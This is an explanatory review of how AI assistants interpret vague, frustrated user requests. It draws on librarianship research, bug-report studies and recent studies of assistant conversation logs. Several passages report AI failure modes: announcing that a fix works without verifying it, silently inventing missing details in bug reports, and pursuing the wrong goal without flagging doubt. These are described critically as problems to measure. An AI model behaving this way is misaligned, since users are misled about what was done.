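# How AI Assistants Should Work Out What Frustrated, Unclear Users Want

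## Why is a frustrated, vague request hard to interpret?

People often turn to an AI assistant when something has failed, they are annoyed, and they can't describe what is wrong. Before it can help, the assistant has to work out what they want from their words and the context, a task called intent inference. It also has to find the fault. Librarians and the designers of early computer systems met the same difficulty decades before language models, and most of the explanation comes from them. Developers now try to teach models this skill. One method is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model that plays the user, called a user simulator, often stands in for real people in training or testing.

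The owner of a small online shop might write to an assistant: "checkout is STILL broken. i click the thing and nothing happens. you said you fixed this. just FIX IT".

The literal demand is to fix it. The goal is that customers can pay. As for the cause, the owner does not know it, and at least three causes fit the message:

- (A) The browser shows an old stored copy of the page.
- (B) The button's script, the small program that should run on a click, fails in this browser.
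- (C) The payment company rejects the request.

In this example, the assumed probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. These matter when the assistant has to decide whether to ask a question or guess. Each cause needs a different fix, and reloading the page properly fixes A but not C.

The demand and the goal are usually met together, but one can be met without the other. If A is true, the assistant's earlier repair may have worked, and a customer who has never opened the old page can perhaps pay already. In that case, the goal is largely met even though the demand is not, and the shop's code needs no further fixing.

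The owner's angry wording is also useful, because "STILL" and "you said you fixed this" show that an earlier fix failed, at least as far as the owner can see. That is a good reason not to repeat the same fix, but a weaker reason to think the fix was wrong, since under A it was right and the owner cannot see it.

An assistant has to work out both what the user wants and what is wrong, and it can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a website owner might complain that nothing happens when they click the payment button. The assistant may understand that customers must be able to pay, but rewrite the button's script when the browser is still showing last week's page. Or it may correctly find that the payment company is rejecting requests, but only make the page display an error message, so that clicking the button does something but customers still can't pay.

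*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) gives the two kinds of doubt separate names, a distinction it credits to QuestBench, an earlier set of test problems in which one missing fact settles the answer. Ambiguity is doubt about which problem the user means, and underspecification is a lack of facts about the case. Formally, a problem is underspecified if the known facts leave more than one answer possible. Someone who knows only that an animal can swim cannot tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin, and someone who knows only that a click does nothing cannot tell A, B and C apart. Because requests for help often have both gaps, it is handier to use "underspecified request" for any request that leaves out information needed to fulfil it, so that several readings or solutions fit.

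### Why people cannot simply say what they need

Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, explained that people who come to a reference librarian find it hard to say more about what they need because they have to describe something they do not know. Taylor distinguished four levels of an information need. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't yet put into words. The conscious need is a mental description of the trouble, still ambiguous and rambling. The formalized need is a question the person can state in concrete terms. The compromised need is the question as the person finally asks it, recast to suit what they expect the system to deliver.

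The shop owner's need might start as unease that orders have dried up, then become the thought that something is wrong with the checkout. A formalized version would include what happens, in which browser, and since when, but the owner seems to have skipped that step. Someone who expects an assistant to carry out commands will send it a command. "Just FIX IT" is therefore a compromised question, meaning one worded to fit what the asker expects the assistant to do.

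According to Taylor, a skilled librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the formalized need, and if necessary to the conscious need, before planning a search. One librarian described a man who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian suggested the spring type used in plugs and jacks, then soldered ones, and learned after a few exchanges that the man meant terminals with wrapped wire. It helped that the librarian had practical experience of radio engineering and could picture the parts.

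Taylor's levels are a way of describing the problem, not a measured result. They come from earlier work rather than the taped interviews with librarians that fill much of the paper, and Taylor remarked that no quantitative data on the process existed. Taylor interviewed librarians whose clients were mostly highly motivated people with substantive questions, and the interviews show that even these clients needed several rounds to make themselves understood.

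*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) extends this argument by proposing that people seek information because they recognise an "anomalous state of knowledge", a gap or inconsistency in what they know about some situation. They generally cannot specify what would resolve it, because that is the knowledge they lack. Search systems of the time nonetheless returned whichever text most closely matched the request, as if the request were a rough description of the ideal answer. It is closer to a statement of what the person does not know. The paper also observes that people rarely want information for its own sake. They usually want it to solve a problem, and they judge the answer by whether it does. The shop owner, for example, has no interest in stored pages or scripts as such.

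Their alternative was to have people describe the problem in a fairly free interview and let the system specify what they needed. In their design study, ordinary matching looked suitable for only two of thirty-five people, given their state of knowledge. That proportion is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the judgement of suitability was intuitive. The practical suggestion still holds, because the shop owner can say what happened when they clicked, even though they can't say which component failed.

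*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (September 2026), a paper on systems that answer questions from tables of data, applies both theories to current software. It also distinguishes users who left out a detail they could supply from users who cannot supply it because they do not know what the system can do or what data it holds. Pressing the second group for a more precise request does not help.

People notice some of what their request left out once they have an answer to react to. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) compared the first and last versions of queries that people reworded after a reply from a deep research agent, an AI system that searches sources and writes up what it finds. The first versions commonly lacked scope, terminology or preferences, and in 21% of the pairs the first version lacked more than one of these. The study included only conversations in which people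 reworded their query, so this figure doesn't show how often first queries fall short in general.

### The wrong word and the wrong question

Even a person who knows exactly what they mean will probably put it in different words than someone else would. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied spontaneous word choice in five areas and found that in each one, two people favoured the same term less than 20 percent of the time. A system that recognises only its designer's favourite word will therefore fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

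In the team's earlier paper, *Statistical Semantics* (1983), 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions telling a typist how to make 25 kinds of correction to a text. The chance that two students used the same main verb for a given correction was 0.08. Each kind of correction came up twice, and students repeated their own verb only 34 percent of the time. Across the paper's four sets of data, agreement on a first word ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. When choosing key words for recipes, people who taught cooking were no better than novices at picking words that others would also pick.

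Even a long list of synonyms can miss the word a user chooses. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reports from the 1987 study that 20 synonyms for a command gave only about an 80% chance of a match. When two people did use the same term, they meant the same command only 15% of the time, with 25 commands to choose from. The shop owner's "checkout" could mean a page, a button or the whole payment process.

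These figures are for single words or short phrases, so they don't give the odds of understanding a whole message. When students in the 1983 study wrote descriptions of common objects, averaging about eight words, other people guessed the object around 80 percent of the time. But those students knew exactly what they were describing, whereas the shop owner knows the symptom well but doesn't know the cause. The researchers left out people with only a vague idea of their target, who are hard to study and, they thought, probably less precise.

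Conversation can also help when two sides use different words for the same thing. In experiments Brennan describes, people queried a simulated computer system that sometimes used a different term from theirs. In the typed version, 94% adopted the system's term after it asked whether that was what they meant, compared with 37% when it only used the term in its answer. If an assistant asks whether "the thing" is the "Pay now" button, both sides can use that name from then on.

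A clear request can still mislead. The Wooledge wiki, a help site for users of the Unix command line, describes one way this happens, called the XY problem. A person wants to do X but doesn't know how, decides that Y would achieve it, and asks about Y after getting stuck. One person asked how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper supplied the command, then asked what it was for, and learned that the person wanted the file's extension. Extensions do not always have three letters, so the literal answer would have failed on some files. The shop owner could have made the same mistake by asking how to delete the button and add a new one, which would not have fixed the rejected payment request.

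*How To Ask Questions The Smart Way* (Raymond and Moen, 2014), a guide for people seeking technical help from volunteers, advises askers to describe the goal, not the step. The advice is sound, but people with an XY problem often cannot follow it because they believe the step is the goal. By Belkin's argument, askers also need some of the knowledge they came to get in order to choose the relevant facts.

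Helpers who look for X, the user's real aim, can also guess wrong. In another exchange on the wiki, someone wanted to start a program under a different user group, and an experienced helper guessed that the real aim was to get the program's sound working. In fact, the person wanted to let games give their audio higher priority. Asking about the purpose still helped, because it exposed a separate misunderstanding in the person's plan.

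### Unclear is not the same as upset

People new to a technology have particular trouble putting a fault into words because they lack the technical terms. Paek and Chandrasekar (2005), in *Windows as a Second Language*, give the example of a newsgroup user who asked "How do I run the Internet on Windows XP?" In the postings they studied from Microsoft help newsgroups, technical terms made up 1.73% of the words in non-experts' questions and 4.32% in experts' replies. The questions were longer than the replies, at about 118 words against 100, so the non-experts were not writing less. Part of the gap may exist because people use fewer technical terms when asking than when answering, and the sample contained no questions from experts. But across all postings, technical terms still made up a smaller share of non-experts' words (2.21%) than of experts' (3.37%).

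*Natural command names and initial learning* (1983) found that typists who had never used a computer thought about editing operations differently from how some text-editing programs defined them, and also used different names for them. Telling such a user the right word does not explain the concept behind it.

Someone writing in a second language may know what they mean and the technical word for it, but lack the English to phrase the rest. Their request may come out as a blunt command because their grammar is limited, so bluntness is poor evidence that they are angry or a beginner. Raymond and Moen added hints for such writers to their guide in 2010.

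Frustration is separate from vagueness. A furious programmer can still quote the exact error message, and the person who wanted to run the Internet asked quite calmly. Polite people may also be frustrated. One of Taylor's librarians thought that most people found libraries very frustrating, yet they would stand diffidently at the desk and begin, "Well, I don't want to interrupt, but". An angry message can still contain useful details. Raymond and Moen recommend a subject line that names an object and then how it deviates from expected behaviour. The shop owner wrote in capitals but supplied roughly that information, naming the checkout and reporting that a click does nothing.

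### Two opposite errors

An assistant that receives such a message can make two mistakes. One is confident misdiagnosis, acting on a wrong reading of the problem without signalling doubt. For example, the assistant might rewrite the script and announce that the checkout now works when the cause was C. The other is over-questioning, asking questions whose answers are not worth the user's time and patience. Replying to the shop owner with a ten-field form would be over-questioning, even if every field were relevant.

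Two responses that fall between them are more useful. The assistant can ask a clarifying question to learn what the user means or what has happened. It can also state an assumption, which means making a guess openly while going ahead, so that the user can correct it. For example, it might tell the owner that the browser is probably showing an old copy of the page, explain how to reload it, and ask to hear if the button still does nothing. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* gives a reason to state the assumption. Users who do not know that a system has made a choice for them cannot judge whether the result reflects what they meant.

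Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on its information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the cause once the user has answered. Information gain is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. It depends equally on answerability, the chance that this user can answer the question correctly. Asking which errors appear in the browser's developer console could do a lot to distinguish A, B and C, but an owner who calls the payment button "the thing" has probably never opened the console.

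## How often do vague requests go wrong in real use of AI?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of the 249,834 conversations it analysed from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, ran into some difficulty. A vague request seems to have played a part in roughly three-fifths of those. The conversations took place between 25 April and 9 May 2026, and the results pool all the Claude models people were using there.

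The Stanford researchers never read these conversations. They wrote questions, such as whether a conversation contained a moment of difficulty, and Anthropic had a Claude model answer them for each conversation. Anthropic's analysis tool, then called Clio, counted the answers or grouped similar ones, and the researchers received only totals and short descriptions. Anthropic could check their write-up for accuracy but had no say in the findings.

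The team did little human checking. For each question, they hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. At first the model matched the human labels 56% of the time, and the team reworded the questions until it matched them every time. Because they tuned the questions on the same ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on others. They also ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which describes the pilot programme behind this study and two others, reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, where use is less casual.

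### Where the trouble comes from

The researchers found "friction" in 49.7% of conversations, counting anything that slows or blocks a user's progress, including misunderstandings, wrong answers, unmet expectations and rounds of clarification. This definition is broad, so the figure is not a failure rate. If the assistant needed two attempts to learn which browser the shop owner was using, the conversation could count even if the button worked five minutes later.

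Among conversations with friction, the classifier attributed the friction to the user alone in 19.4%, nearly always because the request left something out (18.8%). It attributed the friction to Claude alone in 38.6%, mostly because Claude could not do something (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%). It attributed the other 42.0% to both, with the user leaving something out and Claude then misreading the request. Underspecified requests therefore appear to have contributed to about 61% of the conversations with friction (18.8% plus 42.0%), or 30% of all conversations.

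That 30% is a rough estimate. The classifier described each source of friction in its own words, and the tool then grouped similar descriptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) warns against treating such groups as precise measurements, since a second run on the same conversations would group them differently. It also warns that Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one, however minor. Shao and colleagues partly guarded against this by first asking Claude whether there was any friction, and asking about its source only if Claude said yes, but the same tendency could have affected Claude's first answer.

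People tend to make vague requests. The classifier rated how specific each user's language was, from 1 for vague goals with minimal detail to 6 for precise language with explicit criteria. The most common score was 2, which means a general direction that lacks precision, and the mean was 2.74. One passage of the paper mentions a five-point scale, but the question Claude answered had a sixth point, which the team added to stop the model from defaulting to 3. Users were only about a fifth more specific on the highest-stakes tasks than on the most trivial ones.

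The classifier also rated 81.5% of users as blunt, meaning they wrote terse commands with no softening, and 0.9% as rude. Since most people write to Claude bluntly, a command like "fix the checkout" is weak evidence of frustration.

### Would clearer wording have helped?

A better way to measure the effect of vagueness than studying logs alone is to compare answers to the same question in vague and explicit wording. Logs alone can't isolate that effect, because the problems people struggle to describe may also be harder to solve. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (January 2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities, and paired each with a more explicit version. For example, one person had asked how to remove "this", and the explicit version asks how to remove the metal fitting left behind after taking down a white ceiling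 hook. GPT-5.1 wrote the explicit versions and three people checked them.

The team tested six models on both versions and scored each model by the average share of a checklist its answers satisfied, as judged by GPT-5 Mini. All six did better on the explicit version, by 8 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.5% to 56.7%, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano roughly doubled its score, from 21.2% to 43.0%.

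Web search did not make up the difference. With search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions, below the 57.6% it scored on the explicit ones without search. The researchers point out that a question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for. The shop owner's "i click the thing and nothing happens" doesn't either.

But clearer wording probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The new versions also described what the picture showed, and sometimes named a game or product that the asker hadn't, so a model that failed to recognise an object could read what it was. The team had also thrown out questions that strong models answered easily, which would have removed many vague questions that models handle well. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gain was only 3.2 to 6.6 points. Vague wording does seem to lower answer quality, but the Korean figures are probably too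 high for English speakers typing to an assistant.

### How people recover

Claude.ai users took an active step to address the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. The most common step was repair (49.7%), which means correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what was missing. Another 22.3% restated the request.

Shao and colleagues called friction productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or a better result. Friction was productive in 67.1% of the conversations where users disambiguated, for example by asking a question to check whether they and the model meant the same thing, and in 61.8% of those with repair. Restating the request was less reliable, and 19.8% of conversations where users only changed the wording ended unproductively. Among more specific moves, challenging the model's reasoning was most often productive (81.5%), followed by asking for a simpler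 output (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%).

It makes sense that new information helps more than rewording the request, but the comparison is biased towards this result. Clarification is part of the definition of "productive", so a user who clarifies has almost met the definition already. Users who can correct a factual error also know more to begin with.

"Just FIX IT" resembles one of the passive responses in the study, in which users give a terse command or express vague dissatisfaction and leave the assistant to fix the problem. The shop owner is unlikely to volunteer much more, so the assistant will have to inspect the site itself or ask a question the owner can answer.

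### Does success depend on what the user knows?

Users can only supply missing information if they have it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs programs for the user. A Claude model read each session, rated how expert the user seemed at that task, and judged whether they achieved their goal. Success counted as "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, finished code saved to the project, or the user's explicit confirmation.

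Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The gap is smaller if partial successes count, at 77% against 91–92%. When a session ran into trouble, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

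Expertise here meant understanding the task and did not require a programming background. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script had to enforce. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. The shop owner probably knows better than anyone how an order should go through, but would still look like a novice when working out why a button does nothing.

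Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, so the gap between experts and novices is not simply due to experts choosing easier tasks. The expertise ratings are a bigger problem. They were based partly on how precisely the user gave directions, so the study cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of clear wording. They also took into account whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which depends partly on how the session went. Novices may also be less likely to run tests or save code in the expected way, which would make them look less successful on the strict measure than they were.

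### When a coding agent stops to ask

An assistant can make up for some of what a user leaves out by asking. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), researchers had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped and why users interrupted it, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions from late 2025 and early 2026. These were the most common reasons:

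| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
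| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped more often to find out what was happening (21%) than to find out what the user meant (13%). The shop owner's message would mostly call for questions about what is happening, since the goal is fairly clear but the cause of the problem is not.

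These figures are shares of the times Claude stopped, so they don't show how often it should have asked and didn't. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in some of those cases Claude had presumably gone ahead without something it needed. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, partly because new users more often approve each action in advance. New users may also be slower to notice that Claude has misread the problem.

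On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model has some sense of when it is unsure. The company also cautioned that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which it proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the result. Task complexity is also different from vagueness. A vague request to fix a dead checkout button might count as a simple task, so we can't tell from this finding whether Claude asks more when a user has explained too little.

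### What the logs miss

Many users don't complain when an answer fails them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (March 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Looking only for visible failures would have caught 12%.

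The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves with the problem unsolved. *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026), which uses the same definitions, lists clues to a walkaway such as an incomplete last answer and no further message from the user. Some of those clues also fit a user who got enough help and closed the window. Another common pattern was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues the wrong goal so plausibly that neither it nor the user points out the mistake.

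Newer models fail less often. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures counted as invisible, but no real user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained. The annotating models flagged Sonnet 4.6 for responding without clarifying in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original answers, and for making a silent assumption in 10.0%, down from 15.8%. Sonnet was one of the annotators, which may have made the marking more lenient.

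It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other companies' products. Anthropic's data covers only its own users, and the WildChat conversations come from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Logs also don't record what the user wanted. A classifier has to infer the goal from the same vague words the assistant saw, and it can misread them in the same way. If the assistant tells the shop owner to reload the page and the owner replies "ok thanks", the conversation looks like a success in the log whether or not customers can now pay.

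## What do users leave out of bug reports and help-desk conversations?

Chat logs rarely show what a user failed to mention, but bug reports often do. When developers can't find a bug from a report, they have to ask the sender for more information, and the question stays on the public record along with any answer.

### What developers need and what people send

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed developers and bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. After discarding inconsistent responses, they kept 130 of 156 from developers and 215 of 310 from reporters. Developers ticked the kinds of information they had used to fix bugs, then chose up to three that had helped most. Reporters ticked the kinds they had supplied, then chose up to three that were hardest to provide.

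| Item | Developers who found it most helpful | Reporters who found it hardest to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the program's record of where it failed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a small example that triggers the fault) | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% |
| Screenshot | 26% | 8% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 3% |
| Operating system | 4% | 1% |

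Each percentage covers only people who had used or supplied that item. The three most helpful items are fairly hard to provide, while almost anyone can say what they saw. The shop owner's message fits this pattern, since it gives observed behaviour ("nothing happens") and a very short set of steps ("i click the thing").

Reporters left out information even though they generally knew what developers needed. Their ranking of what developers wanted closely matched the developers' own, with a rank correlation of 0.839, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the correlation between what developers found important and what reporters actually supplied was −0.035, or almost no relation. Telling people what to include is therefore unlikely to be enough if they have no easy way to get it. However, the survey covered only reporters who had filed at least 25 reports. A first-time reporter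 like the shop owner probably knows less about what is useful and would find a stack trace even harder to get.

The survey suggests that wrong and missing information both cause delays, although one developer wrote that the biggest causes were "not wrong information, but absent information". Among developers who had encountered each problem, 79% listed errors in the steps to reproduce among their three worst causes of delay, and 74% listed incomplete information. People get even simple facts wrong. For example, reporters filed 205 Eclipse bugs under Windows that turned out to belong under Linux.

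To find out what developers ask for, Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, read 600 randomly chosen reports, half from Eclipse and half from Mozilla. They found 947 questions and sorted nearly all of them into eight groups:

- how to correct the fault (25.3%)
- debugging, such as how the program behaves under other settings (18.6%)
- missing information (15.1%)
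- clarification of something already in the report (12.0%)
- triage, meaning whether the bug is a duplicate and who should fix it (9.9%)
- progress (8.4%)
- whether the problem still occurs (7.2%)
- project procedures (2.6%)

Of the 143 questions about missing information, 51 asked about the person's set-up, such as the version or operating system, and only 16 asked for steps to reproduce the problem. A developer may need to know the operating system before starting, even if it seldom reveals the fault. This may explain why set-up questions were common even though developers in the earlier survey rated the operating system as unhelpful. In the shop owner's case, the browser matters more than usual because cause B depends on it.

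Some of the information developers wanted did not exist yet. In 42 of the debugging questions, they asked someone to try something, such as running the program with a fresh profile, and report the result. The shop owner would have had to try a second browser to know what happens there, so even a perfectly written first message would have left that out.

About a third of the questions (32.3%) never got a response. At Mozilla, users answered only half of the questions put to them, while developers answered 72.2%. Eclipse users answered 69.3%. Of the answers that came, 79.4% arrived within a day.

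Breu and colleagues then looked closely at five reports that contained 27 unanswered questions. Without an answer, developers usually could not reproduce the fault, so they left the report open or closed it with the label "works for me". In one case, developers asked the reporter six questions over two comments, and after months without an answer one of them guessed that the problem had gone away. In another, the reporter replied after a warning that the report might be closed, and the developers soon resolved it. The team chose these five because they had so many unanswered questions, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur. Because developers closed some reports without reproducing the fault, a closed report is poor evidence that the fault was repaired, which matters to anyone who trains or tests a model on such records.

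### Can AI supply the missing details?

A language model can make an incomplete bug report look complete, but it may invent the missing details. *Can We Enhance Bug Report Quality Using LLMs?* (April 2025) describes a test in which researchers removed sections from reports and checked whether models they had trained for the task detected the gaps. Models from the Qwen and Mistral families tended to fill the gaps without telling the user, often by reversing the expected behaviour to produce the actual behaviour, or vice versa. For example, if the expected behaviour is that customers can pay, such a model might write that they can't, which looks like a new fact but adds no information.

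*BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, October 2026) cites a similar result for ImproBR, a tool that improves bug reports without consulting the reporter. When ImproBR's language model worked without the tool's other components, the rate of wrong information rose from 2.9% to 13.7%.

Models do better when the missing information is in the program's code. In *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (September 2025), models added the likely location of the fault, its cause and a possible fix to 492 crash reports. The first location named was correct in 40.2% to 43.1% of cases, compared with 10.6% for the original reports. But a crash usually leaves more technical evidence than a button that does nothing.

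If only the user has the information, the model has to ask for it. Sungur and colleagues tested how well models do this on 429 incomplete reports from Home Assistant, a home-automation program, and Brave, a web browser. The people who maintain the software had asked 1,081 follow-up questions about these reports. Two-thirds of the questions (66.5%) were about details that the project's reporting form did not cover, so completing the form properly would not have been enough.

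The team took each report as it stood before the first follow-up question and had three models write their own questions about it. The models were Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all with reasoning switched off. A fourth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, decided which of the new questions matched the maintainers' questions and returned the reporter's original answers, so that the three models could follow up. Their questions covered between 35.4% (Qwen) and 51.8% (DeepSeek) of what the maintainers had asked, nearly all of it in the first round. These figures may understate the models' performance, because a question that no maintainer asked can still be useful.

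The models were worse at recognizing when they didn't need to ask anything. The team also collected 429 reports of bugs that developers had fixed without hearing from the reporter again. Gemini accepted 16.8% of these reports as complete, Qwen 9.1%, and DeepSeek only one. When the researchers counted only the gaps that a model had rated as severe, the models accepted 48.0% to 66.9% of the complete reports, but also wrongly accepted 10.5% to 19.4% of the incomplete ones. Nobody checked by hand that the 429 reports were complete, but the developers had fixed the bugs without more information, so most of the extra questions would probably have wasted the reporter's time.

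An assistant has the advantage of being able to ask questions immediately. In the Home Assistant project, when maintainers asked for information within an hour of the report, reporters who replied took a median of about half an hour. When maintainers took more than four hours to ask, the median was nearly ten hours. The delay may not fully explain the difference, since easily understood problems might get both faster questions and faster answers, but people are presumably more willing to check something while they are still looking at it.

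The software can also record details so that the user doesn't have to supply them. *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, March 2026) tested a system that captures a screenshot, device details and recent actions, then has GPT-4.1 ask two follow-up questions. Seven gym employees reported two staged faults and two feature requests in their staff app, once through FeedAIde and once through a plain text box, which produced 54 usable reports.

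All seven employees preferred FeedAIde, and one said that having to write so much in the text box made them angry. Two experts scored the bug reports from 0 to 2 on each kind of detail. The average for steps to reproduce rose from 0.14 to 2.00, but this came from the app's automatic log, not from the questions. The average for observed behaviour rose less, from 0.93 to 1.50. The study was small, one of the experts was also an author, and the employees were acting out problems chosen for them. The experts also noticed that when people requested a feature, the AI often asked about its details instead of the problem it would solve, so it could have missed an XY problem.

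Expected behaviour scored 2.00 with both systems because the experts could work it out from even the briefest report, so a chatbot may not need to ask about it. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (October 2025) proposes a chatbot that interviews people as they report a fault. In its example, a user says that the login page freezes after they click submit, and the chatbot asks what they expected to happen. The shop owner could easily answer that, but the answer would not help to distinguish A, B and C. The chatbot's next questions, about the browser and any error message, would be more useful.

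### What public support conversations contain

Bug trackers mostly record exchanges with developers. Several public datasets are closer to the conversations an assistant has with ordinary users. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) contains chat-room conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. *Analyzing and Characterizing User Intent in Information-seeking Conversations* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduces MSDialog, a dataset built from a Microsoft support forum. *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduces FloDial, in which an agent diagnoses a fault by following a flowchart. The Action-Based Conversations Dataset, or ABCD (2021), contains acted customer-service conversations for a fictional online shop. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) draws on Stack Exchange,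 a group of question-and-answer websites.

| Dataset | Who is talking | Size | Labels | Is the cause or outcome known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus | Ubuntu users and more experienced volunteers | 930,000 conversations | None | Only if someone mentions it |
| MSDialog | Users of Microsoft products, company staff and experienced volunteers | 35,000 threads, 2,199 of them labelled | Purpose of each post, in 12 classes | Labelled threads have an accepted answer, but no confirmed cause |
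| FloDial | Paid writers supplying both sides | 2,738 conversations on 12 flowcharts | The flowchart behind each conversation | Yes, the flowchart sets it |
| ABCD | Paid workers playing customers and agents | About 10,000 conversations | 55 kinds of customer request, and the agent's actions | Yes, the scenario and shop policy set it |
| Stack Exchange data | People with technical questions and those who comment on them | About 77,000 posts | A clarifying question and its answer for each post; expert ratings for 500 posts | No |

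Model scores on these datasets from before 2025 are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the datasets. *FloCA* (February 2026), for example, tests a flowchart-following system on FloDial.

The Ubuntu chat logs are the largest of the five collections and the least reliable record of who said what. Many people talk at once in the chat rooms, so Lowe and colleagues wrote a program to separate the conversations. When a message began with another user's name, the program treated it as a reply and searched the previous three minutes for that user's question. If several people answered, the program made a separate conversation for each of them.

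Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*, checked the extracted Ubuntu conversations against chat logs in which people had marked by hand which message answered which. Only 20% of the extracted conversations were correct or matched the beginning of a real one. Another 58% lacked messages, 3% contained messages from other conversations, and 19% had both faults. The data used to train a model may therefore include a volunteer's proposed fix but not the detail that prompted it. Even a correctly extracted conversation often doesn't show whether the problem was solved. Qu and colleagues labelled 200 of the Ubuntu conversations for comparison with their own and found that users seldom reported that a solution had worked.

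MSDialog shows more clearly when people supply what they left out. Two paid workers labelled the posts in each conversation as, for example, requests for information, possible answers or negative feedback. In a typical thread, a user asks a question, someone suggests an answer, the user adds details, and someone suggests a better answer. Users often add these details in the same post that reports the first answer failed. This supports the earlier finding that people notice gaps in a request once they have an answer to react to. It also suggests that an openly stated guess can draw out information, though only after a failed attempt. The shop owner has already reported a failure, but without adding the details.

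Even an accepted answer on the forum does not show what caused the problem. If someone reinstalls a program and it works again, the thread looks solved, but the cause could have been a corrupted file, a bad setting or an old version.

In the acted datasets, the cause or correct procedure is known only because the designers chose it. FloDial covers car and laptop problems, and each conversation follows a path through an existing flowchart. It mainly tests whether an assistant can find the right place on the chart and follow it from there. In 134 of the 484 test conversations used for *FloCA*, the right starting point is partway down the chart, presumably because the user's first message answered the earlier questions. Real users can have a fault that is not on any chart, or be unable to answer the next question on it.

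ABCD is similarly orderly. Its agents had written policies for each kind of request, such as when to allow a refund, so the difficulty is mostly in carrying out the right steps. The workers who played customers also knew from their instructions what was supposed to be wrong. The Stack Exchange data is better evidence of what real helpers need to know, because it pairs their clarifying questions with what the original poster then added. But an answered question was not necessarily the best one to ask, and the data doesn't show whether the answer led to a solution.

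### Recent studies of real complaints

Two more recent studies start from descriptions of broken devices. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, June 2026) uses 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. For each subject, a technician with over ten years' experience wrote reference solutions, using the five most popular Reddit comments as an aid. A second technician checked the solutions and revised 3.1% of them.

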